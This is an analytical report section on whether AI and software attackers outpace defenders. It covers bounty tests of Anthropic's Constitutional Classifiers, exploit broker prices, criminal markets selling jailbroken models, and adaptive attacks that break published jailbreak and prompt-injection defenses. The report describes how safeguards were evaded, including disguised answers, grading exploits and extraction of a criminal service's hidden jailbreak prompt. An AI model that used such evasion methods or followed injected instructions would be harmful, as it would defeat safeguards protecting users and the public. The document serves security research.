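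None of the 113 reports passed. Nine met the half-detail standard on more than six questions, and Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000, mostly for partial successes. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report met the standard on more than five questions. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filters, for example with very long answers that scored points through their length.

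One report appeared to succeed on all ten, but it depended on a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after a filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable for a test of the method, but it wouldn't matter to someone attacking a real product which part was broken.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Compared with a model without the filters, an updated version refused only 0.38 percentage points more and needed 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

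Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The results chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably omits those who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal one but had to supply parts of one answer and rework the jailbreak for several questions. The other two combined several jailbreaks rather than using a universal one, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000.

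The two tests differed too much for their results to show that one defense held and then collapsed. The first test's filter blocked almost half of all traffic, which made it much harder to get past than the second's, which blocked hardly any extra traffic. The second test also had eight questions instead of ten. Its participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, whereas for most of the first test, participants got feedback once and could then resubmit once. A real attacker would have no such grader and might have to try a recipe to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the second test, although in normal use it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and repaired the weakness.

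Chance alone could also explain the difference. If both systems were equally strong and people found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the first test would still have had about a 28% chance of ending without one. Finding none in 4,720 hours is good evidence only against rates higher than about one per 1,600 hours. These calculations also treat all hours as equal, although a skilled attacker is far more likely than a beginner to find a jailbreak in an hour.

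### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the old design again. They set participants eight questions and kept the rule that an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. A jailbreak that got answers to more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability," and one that got answers to all eight was universal. Across 695,000 queries, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal. Those who found the universal ones reported spending 27 hours on average.

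The 27 hours and the 3,700 hours of the public challenge differ because the first is the time one successful person needed and the second includes everyone who failed. An attacker who is confident of being among the best might plan on about 27 hours, but one who has to hire people without knowing who will succeed should expect to pay for many more hours.

In the old design, each filter checked only one side of the conversation, so attackers could disguise an answer so that it made sense only to someone who had also read the question. The successor has a filter that checks both sides. To save money, it runs this filter on only about 5.5% of conversations. A detector first selects them by checking the model's internal activity, which takes very little extra computation because the computer has to calculate that activity anyway.

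Participants attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, after 30 hours of work. During a month of trials on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic estimates the additional computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

| System | Recorded effort | Questions in the test | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals | Computing cost |
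|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,720 hours | 10 | 0 | About 44% of traffic | Too high for practical use |
| Updated version, public challenge | About 3,700 hours | 8 | 1 | 0.38 points above an unguarded model | 23.7% on top of the model |
| Old design, tested again | 695,000 queries | 8 | 4 | 0.07% of traffic | Baseline for the rows below |
| Intermediate two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 8 | 0 in the bounty, but outside experts found some | 0.04% of traffic | 28% of the baseline |
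| Final version | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | 8 | 0 | 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of the baseline |

The best-supported result is that defense came to need much less computing. The amount fell from almost a quarter of the model's computing to about a hundredth, with no sign that the protection became weaker. This is a counterexample to the trend claim.

The evidence that the new system is stronger is more limited. At the old design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, we would expect 1.1 in 198,000 queries and have about a 32% chance of seeing none. The high-risk vulnerabilities also suggest that the new system is stronger, but inconclusively. At the old rate, we would expect 3.7 of them and see one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed four of the eight questions and the reward rules between campaigns, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

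Bounty participants sent the intermediate version 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look stronger than it was.

Disguising a request also tends to make the model less competent, a drawback for attackers that these counts omit. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32% with two of the disguises. Someone who follows a weapons recipe from a model impaired in this way has little way of knowing which steps are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that the loss of competence varied a good deal between jailbreaks, so attackers may find some that reduce it less.

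### Rewards for jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Anthropic's maximum reward rose from $15,000 in the first test to between $25,000 and $35,000 in the later campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a similar sum, $25,000, to the first person who could get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five. All else being equal, the same reward is now offered for an easier task, although the questions may also be harder and the safeguards stronger.

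OpenAI chose the entrants for the 2026 program and required them to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential. Secrecy stops a working jailbreak from spreading, but outsiders can learn the results and the hours spent only if OpenAI publishes them. Anthropic's record is more useful for judging the offense-defense balance, mainly because Anthropic published its failures and the amount of effort behind them.

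In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers AI agents. It accepts prompt injections that take over a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information, but not ordinary jailbreaks. To qualify, an attack has to work at least half the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500.

The 50% rule keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but criminals don't need their attacks to work that often. An injection that works one time in ten earns no bounty from OpenAI, yet if 10,000 agents read it, about 1,000 would follow its instructions. A lack of valid reports would therefore show little about attacks that rarely succeed but cost almost nothing to repeat.

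Google opened a separate bounty program for AI in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000 (Miliani, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*). TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that this program has paid $350,000 and that Google's AI-related payments total $890,000. The $890,000 is about a twentieth of what Google paid for all flaws in 2025.

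Payments per AI flaw have risen steeply from a low start. In 2024, Google paid $55,000 for about 150 reports on its AI products, or less than $400 per report, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that more than 70 reports earned a total of over $400,000 at an event in Tokyo in April 2025. That is more than $5,000 per report, but the event was open only to hunters Google had selected, so the two groups of reports probably differed in quality. Google's top reward for Android is still 50 times its top reward for AI. The gap may mean that AI flaws are easier to find, or that Google expects them to do less damage.

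### What an unclaimed reward shows

An unclaimed $25,000 reward for a universal jailbreak doesn't show that finding one costs more than $25,000. A sensible hunter compares the cost of trying with the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it. If 50 equally skilled people compete for a prize that only the first to succeed can win, each can expect at most $500, even if one of them is certain to succeed. That pays for five hours at $100 an hour. All 50 could reasonably give up after five hours, although one person who worked for 250 hours and learned from every failure might have succeeded.

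Many hunters don't calculate this way, and they work for much less than their time is worth. Anthropic's payments came to about $20 per hour of effort in the first test and $15 in the public challenge. Participants presumably also wanted the reputation or enjoyed the puzzle. At $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours of the challenge would have cost $370,000, so the $55,000 Anthropic paid is a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend to hire the same crowd.

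If a reward for a jailbreak goes unclaimed and the developer reports how many capable people tried, for how long and under what rules, the result puts a rough upper limit on how quickly similar people find that kind of jailbreak. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the safeguard was strong or few people entered the contest.

The developer also can't be sure that nobody succeeded, because logs can reveal a jailbreak that a participant tested during the contest, but not one that somebody developed elsewhere and kept private. Secrecy rules may deter people who want to publish their work, and admitting only trusted entrants excludes the criminals whose abilities matter most. A reward also attracts only finders who have no better use for what they found. Maillart and colleagues worried that bug hunters would take their finds to the black market, and recommended that software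 makers pay quickly and with little fuss.

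## What exploit prices reveal

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it to people who want to use it. Brokers buy exploits and resell them to governments and police forces, and criminals trade them on forums. Some argue that if buyers have to pay more each year for an attack on the same product, defenders must be gaining.

The price of an exploit is an estimate of V in the cost ratio D(V)/V. If the cheapest working exploit for a phone sells for $2 million, an attacker with $1 million and no researchers can't break into it. But the price doesn't measure D, the defender's spending. If the price doubles because the phone's maker has doubled its security budget, attacks have become more expensive but the ratio hasn't changed.

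### Why prices can mislead

RAND's summary of Ablon and Bogart's work, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), attributes most of an exploit's price to its value to the buyer, lack of supply and other factors rather than to labor. Developing an exploit takes a median of 22 days, which would cost $44,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day, while brokers advertise payouts of millions of dollars for an attack on a phone.

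However, sellers also have to pay to search for flaws, and the search often fails. Shwartz (2019), in *Selling 0 Days To Governments And Offensive Security Companies*, warns that a company can hire many researchers, spend millions and find nothing. If each search costs $200,000 and one in ten succeeds, sellers need $2 million per exploit to break even. The difficulty of the work may therefore partly explain the "lack of supply", so RAND's conclusion doesn't rule out price as a measure of security.

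Demand is a more serious problem for the argument. Shwartz, who worked as a broker, says that brokers and offensive security companies had grown in number over the previous five years, and that their budgets had grown too. More buyers with more money would raise prices even if phones became no harder to attack.

Suppose a team spends an average of $500,000 on each working phone exploit and sells one a year to the highest bidder. Each exploit works for ten months before the phone's maker fixes the flaw. One government values access at $200,000 a month and another at $100,000, so the second will bid up to $1 million and the first wins by paying slightly more. The next year, a third government that values access at $180,000 a month joins the bidding. The price rises to about $1.8 million, although the team still spends $500,000 and the phone is no harder to break.

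If the maker then fixes flaws more slowly and exploits last 15 months, the price rises to $2.7 million because security is worse. If the maker fixes them faster and exploits last only five months, the price falls to $900,000. Real buyers do pay more for exploits they expect to last longer. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that forum users typically offered about $2,000 for exploits of patched flaws and more than $10,000 for zero-days.

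Competition among sellers would make price a better measure of difficulty. If other teams could also produce exploits at a cost of $500,000, they would undercut one another until the price was close to that figure. But few people can do this work, and sellers have trouble finding buyers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, an anonymous 2026 compilation produced largely by AI agents, gives an example from a 2007 paper by the security researcher Charlie Miller. One US agency offered Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 for the same exploit if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

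An attacker who can only buy exploits has to pay a higher price whatever caused it. Prices are therefore better evidence of what an attack costs a buyer than of how well a product is defended.

### What brokers and makers advertise

The most valuable phone exploits are "full chains," sets of exploits that together give an attacker control of the device. A "zero-click" chain works without the victim doing anything. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the price list of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as of April 2026, and the last public list of Zerodium, an older broker. The table combines these with earlier figures, mostly from the anonymous compilation, and with the top rewards that Apple and Google offer for reporting flaws.

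| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Various (*Forbes* estimates) | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (disputed) | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2016 | Apple | $200,000 | | |
| 2016 | Exodus Intelligence | $500,000 | | |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $1.5 million (Windows) |
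| 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million | |
| 2024 and April 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $1.5 million (desktop), $2–3 million (mobile) |
| 2025 | Apple | $2 million before bonuses | | |
| 2026 | Google | | $1.5 million | |

Zerodium's price for an iPhone attack rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in January 2019, or about 55% a year. The starting figure is uncertain, because Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* gives it as $150,000. The 2019 price is for a zero-click attack, which the 2015 entry doesn't specify, so part of the increase may have paid for a more useful attack.

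*Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) estimated that brokers' advertised prices rose by about 44% a year, but it doesn't explain how they calculated the figure. At that rate, Crowdfense's top offer of $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019 would have reached about $39 million by 2026. Its actual offer for an iPhone exploit rose to between $5 million and $7 million by 2024, or 11% to 18% a year, and was the same in April 2026. Crowdfense's price for an attack on Chrome for Windows seems not to have changed since 2019, if the two lists describe the same kind of exploit.

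Advertised prices therefore rose very quickly until about 2019 and more slowly afterwards, with most of the later growth in prices for phone exploits. But brokers don't always keep their lists current. When the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million in 2023, its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than they advertised, SecurityWeek reported. Zelenyuk had a reason to make his offer look less extravagant, but Crowdfense's unchanged list may indeed understate what it was paying.

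Apple's top bug bounty rose tenfold in nine years. It was $200,000 when the company announced its first bounty in 2016, and Exodus Intelligence offered $500,000 a week later, according to *After Apple offers $200,000 for iPhone hacks, a private firm offers $500,000*. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, with bonuses that can more than double that amount. Apple compares the attacks that qualify for the $2 million reward with those of "sophisticated mercenary spyware" in an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Apple may have raised the reward because such attacks had become harder to build, or because it had to compete with exploit brokers.

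Secrecy also adds a great deal to the price. TrendAI runs Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organizers report the winning flaws to manufacturers so they can fix them. TrendAI finds that the broker Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for phone exploits as Pwn2Own's prizes of $150,000 to $250,000, but only about two to five times as much for home router exploits. Crowdfense may have stricter requirements for phone exploits, but a difference this large suggests that much of the price is for the chance to use the exploit before anyone fixes the flaw.

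### What buyers actually paid

A broker's price list gives the most the broker might pay for an exploit that meets every condition, and a seller's listing gives only an asking price. In April 2026, a forum user advertised an attack on current iPhones for $17,000, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The broker Crowdfense was offering about 300 to 400 times as much. A seller who had such an exploit would have had little reason to accept $17,000, so the offer may well have been a fraud.

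Confirmed payments are much rarer. Many come from documents that leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. It bought an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500 after the seller asked for $100,000. It also paid $95,000, down from $150,000, for an exploit that gives a program already running on a Windows computer full control of that computer. Crowdfense's 2026 list offers $100,000 for the same type of Windows exploit, so the price has barely changed in twelve years, before adjusting for inflation.

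Hacking Team also bought three exploits for Adobe's Flash player from the same person on similar terms. The price fell from $45,000 in 2013 to $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. Three sales to one customer can't establish a market trend, but they are the closest thing to a series of real prices for the same product.

Sellers could receive less than the agreed price. Tech Monitor reports that Hacking Team paid in instalments and could cancel the remaining payments if someone else was found using the exploit. According to the NATO Association of Canada, buyers feared that a seller would offer the same exploit to several customers, which made defenders more likely to notice it. A Swiss company tried to replace such private deals with an open auction in 2007, but it failed.

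The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into the locked iPhone of an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting. That was 4.5 times the top reward Apple announced a few months later. The price is hard to compare with those on brokers' lists, because the method required having the phone in hand and the FBI bought it during an urgent investigation.

The exploit broker Operation Zero bought eight exploits from Peter Williams, a former manager at the US defense contractor L3Harris, for a total of $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and calls the gap the most important fact in the market. That comparison is misleading, because the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone and the eight exploits may have been worth much less. Williams had also stolen them, so they cost him almost nothing and were hard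 to sell openly.

These payments confirm that exploits can be expensive, but not that prices have risen as quickly as advertised. Checking that would require prices from repeated sales of comparable phone attacks, and brokers keep those sales secret.

### A Russian market for mass attacks

Most criminals don't need a secret attack on a new iPhone. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a Russian forum that supplied tools for attacking large numbers of people. Allodi, who also worked on the study of work-averse attackers, first joined the forum in 2011. It expelled inactive members in 2013 after a prominent trader was arrested, and Allodi had to be active in related communities for more than six months to get back in.

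Sellers on the forum offered exploits in exploit kits, as part of malware, and individually. An exploit kit is a rented service that tries several exploits on visitors to a web page.

| Package | Number | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, rented for three weeks | 6 | $694 | $2,000 |
| Malware with an exploit | 6 | $1,735 | $4,000 |
| Separate exploit package | 26 | $2,973 | $8,000 |

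All the exploits were for flaws that were already public. The median exploit sold separately appeared 75 days after the flaw was published, compared with 294 days for exploits in kits. Newer exploits cost more, presumably because fewer people had installed the patch. These prices therefore depend on how slowly users update as well as on how hard the exploit was to write.

Exploits and malware sold separately became more expensive over time, while kits became cheaper. Averaging the two prices would hide the falling cost of renting a kit for mass attacks.

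Allodi compared the forum's prices with Symantec's records of attacks. When an exploit's price doubled, the odds of finding it in large-scale use fell by half. If an exploit had a 20% chance of being used at scale, a doubled price would correspond to a chance of about 11%. This is a correlation from a single forum with 38 packages. High prices may put buyers off, or sellers may charge more for exploits that few criminals have used yet. Still, it is some evidence that raising the cost of an attack reduces harm even when the attack remains possible.

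Prices in newer listings are much higher. The Russian security company Kaspersky counted about 550 exploits advertised on the dark web in 2023 and 2024, according to Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals*. Exploits that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer were listed at about $100,000 on average. But that average is based on just over 20 listings, and a Kaspersky analyst quoted in EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* warns that some offers are fake and many deals are private. About half of the listings were for zero-days, which Allodi's forum didn't sell, so comparing the two sets of prices doesn't show that exploit prices rose thirtyfold.

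### The market in jailbreaks

Nothing like Zerodium's price list seems to exist for jailbreaks. The Crowdfense list that TrendAI reproduces covers phones, computers, routers and business software, but not AI models. The clearest public offers are AI developers' own bounties of up to $35,000. Criminals also sell jailbreaks, but mostly as part of subscriptions to already jailbroken models.

For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from 2022 and 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious AI services, for a total of 14 different products. Monthly subscriptions cost up to $199. WormGPT, the best-known service, received $28,325 in under two months. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never got access to any of them.

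Similar services cost €60 to €100 a month in 2025, and private installations cost €5,000, according to The Record. In 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined Kriminal, which charges $12.99 to $99 a month. Kriminal claims to have its own model, but its code showed that it mainly forwards requests to xAI's commercial model Grok with a jailbreak attached. Its plans work out at 5 to 6.5 cents a message, including the cost of running the model. ThreatDown doesn't report how often the jailbreak works.

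Much of this market sells access to models rather than ways around their safeguards. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering commercial models at 70% to 90% off through stolen accounts or free trial credits. One service had nearly 900 active users. Buyers pay less for the model but still need a jailbreak for requests it refuses. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says free tools and stolen access are the usual choice at the cheap end of the market, and warns that prices are unstable and many brands are short-lived or fraudulent.

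The evidence on how long a purchased jailbreak works is thin and contradictory. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), jailbreaks on sale have low success rates because developers keep patching them. Yet Lin and colleagues obtained nine services, and all three that were built on jailbreak prompts were still accessible in March 2024, eight to eleven months after release. Five others had disappeared, three because OpenAI retired the models they used and two because their websites closed. However, a service may remain accessible after its jailbreak stops working well.

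A short working life would help explain the low prices, but free sharing is probably at least as important. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious AI projects on two public platforms and collected 182 jailbreak prompts from them and the paid services. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes a forum user who claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day of its release in June 2026 and gave away the complete file. ZeroFox didn't confirm that the jailbreak worked.

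Sellers also struggle to keep a jailbreak secret from their customers. When ThreatDown's researchers prompted Kriminal for its hidden instructions, it output the whole jailbreak. A customer who can copy the product after one month has little reason beyond convenience to keep paying.

Open-weight models are another substitute for jailbreaks. According to SiliconANGLE, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers described them as uncensored or something similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads surely had nothing to do with crime. But a criminal can use one of these models to write a phishing email without defeating a developer's safeguards, which limits what anyone will pay for a jailbreak of a better model.

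Crypters, which disguise malicious programs from antivirus software, are comparable to jailbreaks because both stop working once defenders recognize them. According to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a single use of a crypter can cost a few dollars, while sellers ask $8,000 to $12,000 a month for an exclusive version. If criminals valued exclusive jailbreaks as highly, similar offers should appear on the forums. None of these studies of criminal AI describes such an offer, although a government or a wealthy criminal group could buy an exclusive jailbreak privately.

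Jailbreaks can be hard to find and still sell at low prices, because a seller can spread the cost over many customers. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users. If 2,300 people paid for its cheapest plan, at $12.99 a month, it would take in about $30,000 a month, enough to cover a jailbreak that took $30,000 of work to find. At that price, one person's discovery can make an attack cheap for thousands of others until the developer blocks it.

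## Laboratory attacks on published defenses

The best evidence that attackers outpace defenders comes from researchers who break published defenses. Designers often test a defense against static attacks, a fixed collection that other people wrote without that defense in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defense and adjusts to it. Defenses that stop nearly every static attack have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones, first in image-recognition programs and more recently in language models.

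### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake. For example, a person may still see a horse in an altered picture that an image classifier labels a frog. In a common test of defenses, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to calculate which changes will mislead it most.

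Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them disrupted the calculation attackers use to find changes that make a model misclassify a picture, so standard attacks failed. Such changes still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the calculation. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly. With four of the seven, when each was used alone, the model classified none of the altered pictures correctly.

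Adversarial training did best. The developer attacks the model with altered pictures while it is learning and teaches it the right answers for them. A model trained this way still classified 47% of altered pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories.

Designers then began to test their own defenses adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless got past all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

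Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses for variety and reported every result, so they didn't just pick the weakest. Most of the defended models resisted attack no better than an unprotected one. The researchers conclude that the designers' tests hadn't shown that the defenses worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

Defenders have made slow progress since then. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The share of pictures on which attacks succeed fell by about half in six years, although the comparison is rough because the attacks differed. Training the new model took 300 million computer-generated pictures and more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that existing methods would need about 10<sup>30</sup>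 operations, roughly a billion times as many, to match human performance of about 90%. People don't reach 100% because some attacks change what the picture shows, so the original label no longer fits.

Robust classifiers also lose some accuracy on unaltered images. Those in *VanillaBench* (2026) classified 82% to 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 99% for an ordinary model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work at scale.

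For this narrow problem, attacking seems to cost less than defending, at least when the attacker has the model's parameters. An attack takes a short calculation per picture, while the defender has to pay for a very large training run to gain a few percentage points.

### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) reports the same pattern in defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

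Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after text from an outsider. Three train the model on known attacks. Four are filters, which use a separate model to screen what the main model reads or writes. The remaining two run a hidden check, such as testing whether a model can still carry out a secret instruction after reading suspicious text.

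Nasr and colleagues used three automated methods. The first calculates changes to the attack from the model's parameters, which they used against one defense. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress, in 32 sessions of five attempts per target. The third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks, with a limit of 800 queries to the target. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

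The table covers the defenses tested with the search method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Each success rate is based on up to 80 scenarios. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every test except the one of MetaSecAlign, which is a specially trained version of another model.

| Defense | Kind | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
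|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
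| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other four defenses did no better. The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of targets against RPO, which adds instructions, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which rely on training. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, about as accurately as an undefended model would.

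A static test, which uses a fixed attack, can make a vulnerable model look secure. When GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had no added defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Part of the gap between the static and adaptive results comes from the number of tries, since the search could make up to 800 and the fixed attack is a single template. But the search usually needed far fewer, with a median of 14 against Spotlighting.

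These query counts are the study's closest measure of what an attack would cost. PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful attacks from 13 to 46, or about three and a half times as many. This somewhat understates the protection, because the median leaves out the 29% of scenarios in which the search failed. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so a defender would have lost nearly half of the agent's usefulness in exchange for a modest increase in the attacker's work.

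Contestants beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. People and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The most successful beat 75%, and the other two beat fewer than the search did.

Most individual submissions failed, however. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.4% to 0.9% did against GPT-5 Mini. Both models count as broken, but an attacker would need about two tries on average to break Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 100 to break GPT-5 Mini. That difference matters a great deal if each failed attempt risks detection, as in Lohn's model of layered defenses.

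### How much the attacker gains by adapting

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open-weight models. The researchers had full access to the models and defenses, and they adapted their attacks to each defense. The adapted attacks succeeded against every defense in more than half of 100 test cases. One filter caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

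These results partly reflect a stronger attack rather than a weak defense. The original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases against one undefended agent, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against the same agent with a defense in place. A fair measure of the defense's effect would compare that rate with the adaptive attacks' success rate against the undefended agent.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at the ICML conference, isolates the effect of adaptation better. In it, three leading models of early 2026 attacked one another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model started each round afresh.

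| Defending model | Attacks that succeed in round 1 | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each rate is a share of the 315 contests for one defending model, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. They are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the tasks were different and the attackers had 15 tries instead of 800.

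Jain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which all attackers had 15 tries, but some could not see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36. In this experiment, learning from failure mattered more than the number of tries.

When the defending model could also remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% of 54 contests. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new conversation for each attempt, unless the developer links conversations from the same user.

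An attack adapted to one model may not work on others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67% worked on the same model but only 12% worked on a different one. An attacker who has to start again for each new model has to do more work than one who can reuse a single attack everywhere.

Most pairings of models in the benchmark had only five contests per scenario. The results may also understate both defense and attack. The defending models had no real tools. The attacking models had safety training and sometimes refused to attack, so skilled human attackers might well have done better.

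### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, information that an ordinary user would not have. Against filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence that each text was an attack. They justify this with a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, that a defense should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. The test then measures the defense rather than the limits of one attacker. They add that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary computers can beat it in a day.

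A successful attack made with full knowledge of a defense is a good reason to reject the designer's claim of robustness, and that knowledge probably doesn't explain away the results. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing how the defense worked and in 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped the attack in only about a fifth of scenarios. The people in the contest had no special access.

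But the assumption leaves the claim about cost mostly untested. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The contest's prizes averaged about $500 for each of its 40 challenges, but a prize, like a bug bounty, doesn't measure what the work would cost. The bounty tests of Constitutional Classifiers are more useful because they recorded the hours spent.

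The studies also mostly test one research defense at a time. A deployed product may combine several and suspend users who keep triggering them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against combined filters, but their attackers never risked losing an account. They left out agents that fix their plan before reading outside text, because that design would have blocked the attacks in most of the scenarios.

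### Unclear targets

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. In an image test, each picture has a right answer, and the attacker can change the picture only within a set limit. A language model accepts any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers can't prove that a defense works unless they can define the attacks it must stop.

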